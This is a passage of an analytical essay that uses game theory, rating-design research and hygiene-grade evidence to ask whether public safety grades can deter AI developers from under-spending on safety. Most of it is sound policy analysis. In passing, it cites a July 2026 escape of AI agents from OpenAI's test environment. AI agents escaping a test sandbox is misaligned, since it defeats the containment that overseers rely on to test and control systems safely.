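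0.9·ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116.

There can therefore be only about 20 such periods on average. In the worst case they all come first, the firm earns nothing in them, and it earns 2 in every period afterwards.

With a discount factor of 0.999, this guarantees the firm a discounted average of 1.96, close to the 2 it would earn if it could publicly bind itself to high effort. With a factor of 0.99, the guarantee is 1.64. At the running example's 0.9, it is only 0.25, less than the firm could earn by never making an effort. Even if customers initially believed there was a 50% chance that the firm was committed, the guarantee would rise only to 1.07. A firm may do better than its guarantee, but a rating body can't rely on this theorem unless developers are very patient or its measurements are much more accurate.

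### Why reputations fade

Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee describes the firm's prospects at the start of the game. Cripps and colleagues prove that if the firm is in fact opportunistic, customers eventually become almost certain of it, however patient the firm is.

Customers must eventually find out which type the firm is. If they never did, the grades would have to look the same in the long run whichever type it was, so customers would have to expect high effort from an opportunistic firm too. They would buy the customised product and dismiss any low grade as a mistake. But a firm whose customers ignore low grades does better with low effort, which contradicts what the customers expect.

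The same difficulty can arise within a single period. If outsiders were certain that an opportunistic developer would comply this quarter, they would learn nothing about its type from a low grade, so the grade would not harm its reputation. The developer would then have no reputational reason to comply. It must therefore under-spend at least some of the time, and over many periods these lapses reveal its type.

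Cripps and colleagues' result depends on noise. If outsiders saw spending exactly, one lapse would expose an opportunistic developer, and the fear of exposure could keep it compliant forever. With noisy grades, a bad grade after one lapse looks like a false alarm. The result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's because Fudenberg and Levine fix customers' initial belief and consider more and more patient firms, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix the firm's patience and consider what happens once the belief has fallen so low that this patience no longer guarantees the firm much.

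Once the firm has lost its reputation, the players approach an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that the firm is opportunistic. The firm may then make low effort in every period, or the rating protocol's penalties may sustain compliance even without the reputation. A rating body would therefore be unwise to relax its penalties when a developer comes to seem trustworthy.

Cripps and colleagues also assume that a player's type never changes, and they suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to renew uncertainty about that type. But companies do change. For example, outsiders had reason to reconsider their beliefs about OpenAI when both leaders of its team for controlling highly capable AI left in 2024.

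Suppose that each period there is a 5% chance that new managers take over a developer, and a 10% chance that any new managers are committed. Even an endless run of high grades can then raise outsiders' belief that the developer is committed to only about 90%. A low grade would then lower that belief to 61%, and an *S* of 4.9 would be enough to deter under-spending. This still assumes that outsiders expect an opportunistic developer to under-spend, but it shows why a little doubt about a company's future management can help keep it careful.

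### How much history to show

A rating body could also preserve doubt by hiding old evidence. In *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, Ekmekci (2011) considers a seller whose buyers see only an announcement from a central body that observes every past signal. If the seller has some initial chance of being committed, a system with a finite number of possible announcements can give the seller almost the full value of commitment after every history, so the reputation need not fade. Without that chance, hiding information can't improve on the payoffs already attainable in this game.

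Showing only the last five grades illustrates the principle, though Ekmekci's result covers more general systems. In the running example, outsiders would be at most 68% sure that a developer was committed, even after seeing five high grades. A low grade would reduce their belief to 19% and stay on display for five periods. Outsiders would learn too little from the latest grade alone, because a single high grade raises their initial belief from 10% to just 17%.

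Permanent records can distort good conduct as well as fail to prevent bad conduct. *Bad Reputation with Simple Rating Systems* builds on earlier work showing that an expert with an unlimited record may choose one action too often because it looks good. An honest mechanic, for instance, might avoid recommending costly repairs even when they are necessary. Ratings with a limited memory do better in this setting than a full record or none. An AI developer might similarly delay a harmless product because delays look responsible.

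None of this is likely to work for AI developers, because journalists and rivals would keep copies of every published grade. A body that rates four famous companies can keep its measurements confidential, but it can't hide past grades the way a marketplace can control what buyers see about thousands of obscure sellers.

If the rating only triggers penalties, the length of the history matters much less. Dellarocas (2005), *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, assumes that everyone knows a seller's costs and abilities, so there is no type to discover. The maximum efficiency is then the same however many past ratings the published rating summarises, and it falls short of the ideal by an amount related to the chance that an honest seller gets an unfair bad rating. An earlier version, Dellarocas (2003), *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback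 Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, finds that publishing only the latest rating works as well as publishing the entire history.

Some of the advice in that earlier version shouldn't be applied to AI. The paper recommends counting a missing rating as a good one, which makes sense when a buyer hasn't bothered to leave feedback. But a developer could exploit that rule by refusing to let anyone measure its spending. The paper also recommends starting newcomers with the worst rating, so that cheats gain nothing by returning under a new name. A frontier developer can't easily change its identity, so the rule would mainly burden genuine newcomers.

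How often to publish is a separate choice. *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?* (Dellarocas, 2006) shows that publishing a summary after every few transactions can produce more cooperation than publishing each rating immediately, if honest sellers earn a high enough profit margin. Batching ratings reduces noise, but cheating can then go unnoticed for longer (Smith School of Business, *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas*), as with the yearly grade in the running example.

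A rating body that combines old and new measurements can weight them unequally. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2018) find that the rating that motivates the most effort from a worker whose ability is uncertain is a weighted sum of past observations. Under that rating, more effort today may even lower some of the worker's future ratings.

### Coarse grades and manipulation

Ekmekci's result supports coarse ratings of the past. It doesn't imply that a grade should hide small differences in the latest measurement, particularly if developers can influence that measurement.

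Saeedi and Shourideh (2020), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, study a company that makes an effort, sees the result and may then pay to distort what the rater observes. Customers pay what they expect the product to be worth, given its rating. When the company can't distort anything, the best rating may report some ranges of results exactly and lump others together under one grade. When the company can distort results, and larger distortions are increasingly costly, its expected reward shouldn't jump at any point, because a jump would give companies just below it a strong reason to cheat.

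The pass mark of 7.4% creates such a jump. A developer that knows its figure will come out at 7.3% can avoid the whole loss of 1.39 by relabelling a tenth of a percentage point of its computing power as safety work. If the loss instead grew evenly from zero at 10% to 1.39 at 5%, the same relabelling would reduce the loss by less than 0.03. To keep developers from drifting below 10%, the scale would also have to reward measurements somewhat above 10%, since half of a compliant developer's measurements fall above that level.

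The rating body could create a smooth scale by publishing the measured figure. It could also keep two grades and draw the pass mark at random after developers had reported, so that no developer knew exactly how much relabelling would be enough. Saeedi and Shourideh's best rating uses both methods, under some assumptions about how results are distributed. It reveals middling results exactly and adds uncertainty at the extremes. It reveals more as manipulation gets easier, because motivating real effort then requires larger differences in reward, even though these also encourage some manipulation.

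*Harvesting Ratings* shows how firms can manipulate customer reviews by temporarily lowering their prices, which wins them favourable reviews that don't reflect product quality. Customers of an AI developer might likewise give good reviews to a cheap or helpful model while knowing nothing about its maker's safety work. A rating body that measures safety spending directly avoids this problem, but developers could still relabel other spending as safety spending.

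### The rating body's own incentives

A rating body that depends on the companies it grades may not want accurate grades. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models an online platform that labels sellers good or bad and takes a commission on each sale. Accurate labels increase the platform's revenue by attracting honest sellers. But labelling some dishonest sellers as good also increases revenue, because those sellers then sell more.

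The platform can't go too far, because honest sellers must still earn more than dishonest ones. If *α* is the share of honest sellers that it labels good and *β* the share of dishonest sellers that it labels good, the condition is

*α*(*r* − *c*) > *β*(1 − *c*),

where *r* is an honest seller's gain from a sale, 1 is a dishonest seller's gain and *c* is the commission. With *r* at 0.85 and *c* at 0.72, a platform that labels 90% of honest sellers correctly could label up to about 42% of dishonest ones as good before trade collapsed. If changing its accuracy costs money, the platform may even pay to make its labels worse. Accuracy can become profitable when the platform is free to set its commission, since a higher commission leaves honest sellers with thinner margins and makes them harder to keep.

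Replacing the commission with a flat fee doesn't fully solve the problem. In an example by Saeedi and Shourideh, a rater serves two kinds of company, one of which finds effort more costly. If the rater publishes exact ratings, it can charge a fee of 0.25, and the companies choose effort levels of 0.5 and 0.8. If it gives all results above 0.353 the same rating, it can raise the fee to 0.259, because the company with costlier effort gains from the vaguer rating and will pay more for it. The rater earns 4% more, but effort falls to about 0.46 and 0.59, which lowers the average by about a fifth.

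Vong (2019), in *The Dual Role of Ratings*, finds more hopefully that a self-interested rater behaves as a benevolent one would if effort costs firms little enough. Here too the rated firm pays a fee in advance, but customers don't know whether it is capable of good work. When effort costs are low enough, the rater earns most by getting capable firms to work hard in every period, because that makes them most valuable to customers. It does so with opaque ratings that never fully reveal which firms are capable, and it accepts incapable firms as clients to keep customers uncertain.

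In Vong's model, the rater must commit to its method in advance. A rater that could quietly improve a paying client's grade might behave worse. The model also counts only the gains of the firm, its customers and the rater, so it doesn't show that a profitable safety rating would protect bystanders. Charging every developer the same compulsory levy, whatever its grade or sales, would at least remove the rater's incentive to please developers.

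### Whether buyers of AI services fit the models

These results rely on observers who differ in what they see and how they respond.

| Result | What observers see | How they respond |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Levine; Cripps and colleagues | All past signals | Each plays once and chooses what is best for that period |
| Ekmekci | Only the body's announcements, never past signals | Each buys once |
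| Dellarocas | A summary of past ratings | Each buys once and rates the seller honestly |
| Saeedi and Shourideh; Vong | One rating | Pay what they expect the product to be worth |
| Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin | A good or bad label | Buy if they expect to gain, knowing how accurate labels are |

Individual subscribers to an AI service resemble these buyers in that they are numerous and none expects to influence a developer's budget single-handedly. But they use the same service repeatedly, and few are likely to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each new grade.

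In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model less attentive users, some of whom check a developer until it has behaved safely several times in a row and only occasionally after that. After one round, an unsafe developer loses the users who check but keeps its revenue from those who never do. Suppose adoption is worth 2 to the developer in each of ten rounds, safety costs it 0.5 per round and there is no penalty. A safe developer then earns 1.5 per round whether or not users check. An unsafe one averages 0.2 per round if users always check and 2 if they never do.

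In the long run, the model leads to one of three outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that is widely adopted, or safe AI that is widely adopted. Safe AI is widely adopted only if the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. A public rating could make checking easier, but users' trust can't replace the penalty.

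A more basic mismatch is that all of the trading models assume the buyer suffers when the seller cuts corners. If most of the harm from a rare, large disaster would fall on bystanders, a customer has little selfish reason to care whether a developer is committed to safety. Governments, insurers, prospective employees and rival developers are more likely to care. They are few, they stay for many periods and they keep their own records. Mailath and Samuelson explain that reputation gives weaker guarantees when both sides are long-lived. However, a government can write its response to a low grade into its purchasing rules in advance, so that the penalty doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the developer's character.

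## Whether the race lasts long enough for future penalties to deter

A low grade harms a developer only later, and only if the developer still has something to lose by then. It would change nothing once one developer was so far ahead that customers and governments couldn't do without it, or once a disaster had shut down the whole industry. A developer that expects either outcome soon has less reason to comply now, however accurate the rating is.

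### The effective discount factor

Until now, the running example's discount factor of 0.9 has covered everything that makes later payoffs count for less. Let it now stand for patience alone, and let *h* be the chance that the contest ends decisively before the next period. The effective discount factor is then

0.9 × (1 − *h*).

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same product of discount factor and survival probability for two firms that keep prices high by threatening each other with a price war. The threat works if the firms' discount factor is at least 0.5. If an outside innovator has a 20% chance of wiping out both firms each period, the discount factor must be at least 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The threshold is the same if the innovator is one of the two firms, as long as cheating doesn't affect which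 firm innovates.

For a penalty *L* that falls on the low-rated developer alone, complying pays if

(0.5 − 0.1) × 0.9 × (1 − *h*) × *L* ≥ 0.5.

If customers and governments can't impose a penalty above 1.5, future penalties deter only when the effective discount factor is at least 0.83. Deterrence therefore fails once the chance that the race ends decisively exceeds about 7% per period. At that rate the race would last 13 or 14 periods on average, or a little over three years if each period is a quarter.

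| Chance that the contest ends, per period | Individual penalty needed | Collective reversion needed, four developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | 6 periods |
| 5% | 1.46 | 8 periods |
| 10% | 1.54 | 19 periods |
| 20% | 1.74 | no length suffices |
| 50% | 2.78 | no length suffices |

The chance that the race ends only slightly weakens an individual penalty that arrives in the next period. Even a 20% chance raises the penalty needed by only a quarter, and the 7% limit is low mainly because the maximum of 1.5 is only slightly above 1.39. The same chance weakens a collective reversion much more, because the resulting losses are spread over many later periods.

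Market growth, by contrast, makes future penalties a stronger deterrent. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if a market grows at rate *g*, firms act as if their discount factor were multiplied by 1 + *g*. If a developer's business grew by 10% per period, and the cost of a low grade grew with it, the 7% limit would rise to about 16%. They warn, however, that growing markets also attract new firms, which makes cooperation harder.

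All of this assumes under-spending doesn't help a developer win. Suppose winning is worth 20 in today's terms, twice what a developer can expect from permanent cooperation, and under-spending for one period raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Under-spending then gains the developer 0.2 on top of the 0.5 it saves, so the penalty would have to be at least 1.94 to deter it. A maximum penalty of 1.5 would be too small even if the race were to last a very long time. A final prize can therefore weaken a rating's deterrent effect more than a short horizon does.

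Developers may also differ in how long they expect to stay in the race. One that is falling behind may expect to drop out well before the end, so future penalties may deter it less. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, when both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and only barely.

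### A known end and an uncertain one

If everyone knew which period would be the last, no future penalty could deter under-spending in it. If customers followed a fixed purchasing rule, they would still penalise low grades in every earlier period, so deterrence would fail only in the last. If the penalty were instead that rivals stopped complying, it would also fail to deter under-spending in the second-to-last period, because rivals would stop complying in the last period anyway. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier period, so the penalty would not deter under-spending in any of them.

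In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had pairs of participants play a prisoner's dilemma that either had a fixed number of rounds or ended at random, with the same expected length. They cooperated more when the end was random. In the final round of fixed-length games, they cooperated about as rarely as in games played only once (9% of the time). When there was a three-in-four chance of another round after each one, they cooperated 38% of the time.

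Dal Bó also compared two sets of payoffs when each round had a one-half chance of being followed by another. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of rounds under the payoffs that made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and in less than 3% under the payoffs that didn't. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of such experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), also found that cooperation is more likely when an equilibrium can support it. The incentive condition is therefore a useful guide to behaviour, but meeting it doesn't ensure reliable compliance.

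### When the end would be a shared disaster

The risk of disaster shortens the expected length of the race, but it also gives developers a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on ratings. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, works out how strong that reason has to be for developers to hold back.

In that model, the two firms share a risk of ruin once capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, and the risk can increase with the gap. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. The firms can race or pace themselves by staying level with safety knowledge.

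Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. Two costs determine what the firms do. If both slow down from full speed to the speed of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If a firm with a small lead slows down alone, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profit at the full rate.

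| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between the two costs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing |

Suppose that *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10% and safety moves at half of full speed. The two cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. With a discount rate of 15% and a constant hazard of 8% whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, pacing together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm and racing together is worth 7.7, so both firms would rather pace. But if one firm expects the other to race, it races too, because slowing down would lower its annual profit growth by 10 percentage points to avoid a hazard of 8%.

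The firms can sustain pacing in the middle region by threatening to race forever if either departs from it. They can carry out this threat without customers or a rating body, but each must be able to see the other's progress. Above the upper cutoff, racing is not a firm's best choice, even if its rival always races. The pacing strategy still allows the firms to race when capabilities are already so far ahead of safety that waiting for safety to catch up isn't worthwhile.

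The firms in the model count only their own profits, so they can accept risks that the public would not. At a disaster risk of 4% a year they would race, even though the chance of a disaster within 20 years would be 55%. A rating could be most useful in this situation, and the chance that a disaster ends the race, about 1% per quarter, is far too low to undermine it. In the running example, the disaster risk would have to be about 26% a year to undermine the rating, well above the level at which these firms restrain themselves.

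This reassurance applies only if the race would end in disaster for everyone. If it would end with a winner, an earlier end weakens the rating and gives each developer more reason to hurry. Whether one expects a rating to work may therefore depend more on how the race will end than on how soon.

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If safety moved at three quarters of full speed instead of half, they would fall to 2.5% and 5%, and an 8% hazard would exceed both, leaving only pacing. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as fixed. If more spending raises it, a rating that increases safety spending could also help developers slow down together.

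### Progress that rivals see too late

Restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide what they have built. In an extension of the model, a firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed lag, and until then they don't affect profits or risk and its rival can't see them. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead, which it keeps even if its rival races from then on.

Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive at any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. With the numbers above, that maximum is about one year at a hazard of 5.5%, two years at 6% and eight years at 8%. Secrecy therefore does the most damage where the firms only just prefer restraint. The model may understate the problem because it assumes that undeployed systems carry no risk. The escape of agents from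 OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 is a reason to doubt that assumption. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies, which would shorten or remove the lag.

Developers also need to find out when a rival has slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms can permanently stop developing, and its rival learns of this after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground while the risk of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, which makes disaster certain. No such equilibrium exists if each firm immediately sees when the other stops and the risk would eventually justify stopping.

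Faster news also tempts each firm to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If firms also suspect that a rival might never stop, a moderate improvement in transparency can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and only a larger improvement restores it. A rating body therefore can't assume that every small gain in speed will help. It should also report restraint as promptly as under-spending.

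### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond, and that time can shrink even when nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause agreed by two countries, one of which starts six months behind. Their capabilities stay frozen during the pause, but both continue to add computing power. So the later the follower secretly resumes development, the less time it needs to catch up with the frozen leader.

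At the start of the pause, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the six-month gap because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that help fades as the gap closes. After two years of growth in computing power, catching up takes 5.7 months.

In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer in time, and 1.0 if both race. A secret advance that the other country discovers in time leads back to a race. If monitoring produces *m* findings per month on average and the country has *w* months to respond, the chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Complying pays if

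2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 + e^(−*mw*) × 3.2,

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. A 32% chance of timely discovery is therefore enough to deter, although a country that advanced anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can't exceed about 0.056. The response time must then be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

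| Month of the pause | Months needed to catch up | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. The agreement can be sustained until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader would extend the original date to month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement could be sustained only until month 10.9. Countries that are more alike have even less time. At the outset, a follower six months behind but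 with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

These dates rest on assumed payoffs, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The example also assumes milder risks than the AI scenario behind the rest of the model. Under that scenario's risks, the agreement can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would prefer to wait even after discovering a rival's secret advance, so its threat to resume would not be credible. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the model the leader would still finish first if it restarted on schedule. A country that cared only about finishing first would therefore have less to fear from being overtaken.

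The shrinking response time doesn't depend on those payoffs, so it carries over to a rating. A reporting schedule that is fast enough this year may be too slow next year, even if developers' visible positions haven't changed.

### Evidence that the contest continues

So far, no developer has taken a permanent lead. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI capability into one index, and the top position on that index changed hands four times between August 2025 and March 2026. Google overtook OpenAI in November, OpenAI regained the lead in December, Google took it again in February, and OpenAI took it back in March. The margins of error overlap, so some of these changes may not be real, but the scores show no sign of one developer pulling away.

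Followers also stay close to the leaders. The best models whose weights anyone can download were an average of four months behind the best closed models in the first months of 2026, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Within a year, followers can thus reproduce most of what a leader achieves. Still, every model at the frontier in that period was American, so Chinese developers caught up with older models without overtaking the leaders. The comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, and a developer's unreleased models may be further ahead.

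Developers have a stake in later periods because customers pay for AI services by subscription or by use, so a low grade this quarter can reduce revenue in the next. A developer that must raise money repeatedly for new chips also has reason to care how investors will see it next year.

Almost 16 quarters have passed since the start of 2023 without a decisive end to the race, but this doesn't establish that the chance of one has been low enough for future penalties to deter. If the chance had been 7.4% per quarter, the limit in the running example, there would still have been a 29% chance of the race lasting 16 quarters. The record is better evidence against a much higher chance. At 17% per quarter, the chance of the race lasting that long would have been about 5%.

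The more serious doubt is whether the future will resemble the past. In the scenario that Gan uses, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and the second half of that progress takes about three months. If the race lasted only those six quarters, its chance of ending would average about 17% per quarter, concentrated near the finish. If developers believed this, a maximum penalty of 1.5 would not deter them. The scenario's timing is only a judgement, but developers act on what they expect, and several openly plan for AI that speeds up AI research.

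### How quickly a grade must follow conduct

A rating body can't control when the race ends, but it can shorten the time between under-spending and its consequences. Suppose that each period in the running example is a quarter and that measurements are equally accurate however quickly the body publishes them. If the penalty *L* arrives *k* quarters after the conduct, it deters under-spending as long as

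0.4 × (0.9 × (1 − *h*))ᵏ × *L* ≥ 0.5.

The table gives the longest delay that satisfies this condition.

| Chance of an end, per quarter | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 2.2 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 months | 16 months | 39 months |
| 5% | 3.5 months | 11 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 2.6 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 20% | 1.7 months | 5 months | 13 months |

The delay includes the time customers and governments take to respond. Anthropic published its computing figures for mid-July in September, about two months later. That would be soon enough with a penalty of 1.5 and a 10% chance that the race ends, but only if customers then reacted within a few weeks. Dean and Larsen's proposal to publish audited totals every two weeks would leave them more time to react.

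The chance that the race ends raises the required penalty most when grades are yearly. If that chance is 7% per quarter, the penalty needed to stop a developer from under-spending in the first quarter alone rises from about 4.7 to about 6.3 with a yearly grade, but only from 1.39 to 1.49 with a quarterly one.

The possibility that the race will end also favors faster ratings over more accurate ones, because it acts like a higher discount rate. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the best rating period is one divided by the discount rate. If participants discount the future by 20% a year, adding a 20% yearly rate of the race ending shortens the best period from five years to two and a half. A rating body could also publish a grade every month based on the latest three months of measurements, which would shorten the wait without relying on a single month's data. It would have to calculate the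 error rates for the overlapping grades together, because one bad measurement would affect three of them.

The shrinking response time that Gan describes suggests planning in advance for checks to become more frequent. In the pause example, a standard of detecting a secret advance within a year looks adequate on the first day, but by month 12, a country that discovered an advance ten months after it began would already have been overtaken. A rating body could likewise move from quarterly to monthly grades as developers' computing power grew, without waiting for evidence that quarterly grades had stopped working.

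Publishing grades promptly achieves little if buyers are locked into contracts. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. Because the contracts were larger and rarer, suppliers were more tempted to undercut rivals, and any retaliation was delayed. A government that wants its purchases to support a safety rating should instead sign shorter contracts or reserve the right to leave after a low grade. A developer that has just won a five-year contract with no such clause has little to fear from that customer until renewal, and by then the race may be over.

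## What a low grade costs, and whether ratings have changed conduct

The running example assumes that a developer loses at least 1.39 when it gets a low grade, but doesn't specify who would impose that loss. A rating body only publishes grades, so the loss has to come from customers, governments, insurers, investors and employees, who all care about other things besides a developer's safety spending.

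### Who could make a low grade costly

Business customers have a selfish reason to avoid unsafe AI models, because the mistakes cost them money. In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake. But each agency negotiates the fee it pays the developer, and will pay less for a chatbot that it expects to make costly mistakes. With a flat subscription, the developer therefore bears a share φ of the extra cost, where φ measures its bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1.

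If φ is one half and a low grade leads customers to expect extra accident costs totalling 2 in the next period, the developer loses 1 in fees. That is too little to deter under-spending. The expected extra costs would have to reach 2.78 to deter it. Rival developers, which Tsoy's main model leaves out, could make the loss larger by giving customers alternatives. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, and customers have little selfish reason to pay for protection against those.

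Buyers may still act on a grade if the rest of the market does. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) plans to give companies three to five stars for cybersecurity and to list them in a public registry that buyers can consult when choosing suppliers. Three stars require a self-declaration that security experts confirm, and four require certification by a third party. Kanai and Matsuura, in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, model a market in which a share *θ* of business is open only to companies with stars. A company's opportunities to do business then number

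*N*·(1 − *θ*) + *θ*·*N*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number before the system existed and *N*ᵢ is the number for a company with *i* stars once every buyer uses the system. For a company without stars, *N*ᵢ is zero.

In an invented example, each opportunity earns 1, full adoption would bring 10 opportunities to a three-star company and 12 to a four-star one, and three stars cost 3 more than they save by preventing attacks. Getting three stars pays once *θ* reaches 30%. A fourth star costs another 1.5 and adds at most 2 opportunities, so it pays only once *θ* reaches 75%. Kanai and Matsuura's simulations also show that generous subsidies for three stars can leave companies stuck at that level. In the invented example, if moving up meant giving up a subsidy of 1, the fourth star would never pay.

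An AI safety rating needs a critical mass of buyers too. If losing all its customers for one period would cost a developer 5, then customers who provide at least 28% of its business would have to leave after a low grade. A large government could account for much of that share by itself, but it may not want to use its purchases to reward caution. Anthropic has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. According to the institute, it lost its Pentagon contract after it refused a demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

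Insurers could charge developers with low grades higher premiums, but only to cover harms that the developers would have to pay for. The institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, so liability is becoming a real prospect for some everyday harms. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) compares liability with ratings in a model of companies whose clients can't see how much they spend on cybersecurity. If a company can buy a credible rating, fewer attacks succeed, but spending still falls short of what companies would choose if clients could see it. Making companies liable for their clients' losses closes that gap, as does a legal minimum for spending. Ratings don't close it because the attacker adapts, shifting enough of the damage from clients to the companies that the companies protect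 themselves without paying for a rating. Most AI accidents involve no such attacker, so ratings might work better there, but the model gives no reason to prefer them to liability where liability is available.

Investors have reacted both to security failures and to published figures. Ahnert and colleagues cite evidence that a successful cyberattack reduces shareholders' wealth by more than the company's direct costs. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that companies whose share prices fell most when the United States first published data on toxic emissions later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Anthropic will face this kind of pressure if it sells shares to the public. But investors who expect safety work to slow a company down could welcome a low grade.

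Employees and recruits are scarce enough to matter to a developer. The institute's reviewers noted dissent at Google DeepMind over military contracts, and employees across the industry signed the July 2026 petition about competitive pressure. But these employees were responding to what they already knew. A public grade gives current staff little new information, so it is more likely to influence people deciding whether to apply.

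Regulators can impose the largest losses. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. Such a suspension could cost a company far more than any fall in sales, but the department was not responding to a low safety grade. Ratings may influence regulators more slowly, through new laws. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that legislators increasingly build reporting requirements around the safety frameworks companies write for themselves. Regulators could then use a poor rating of a framework to decide which company to examine first.

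### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are among the most closely studied public ratings. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to put in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) uses inspection results, tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the change, with a main sample of 13,544 restaurants. Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times, which helped Jin and Leslie separate the effect of the cards from other trends.

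They reported that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in 5% more revenue than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness also fell by 20%, which suggested that kitchens had become cleaner, not just that inspectors had become more generous.

That last result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to more than 25. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before the cards appeared, so admissions there were already falling from a peak in 1994. They also found the same "effect" when they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their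 grading. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to central and northern California, but agree that the fall is insignificant relative to the rest of the south. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene beyond Los Angeles. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible, since the cards would have had to protect ten counties at once. Contaminated eggs, mainly from one large ranch, and the reforms that followed are a simpler explanation for the rise and fall in admissions.

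Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue. The grades may well have influenced customers, and restaurants may have tried harder as a result, but there is no longer good evidence that fewer people fell ill. Customers' reaction was also modest. For the developer whose whole business is worth 5 per period, a 5% loss would be 0.25, less than a fifth of the penalty needed.

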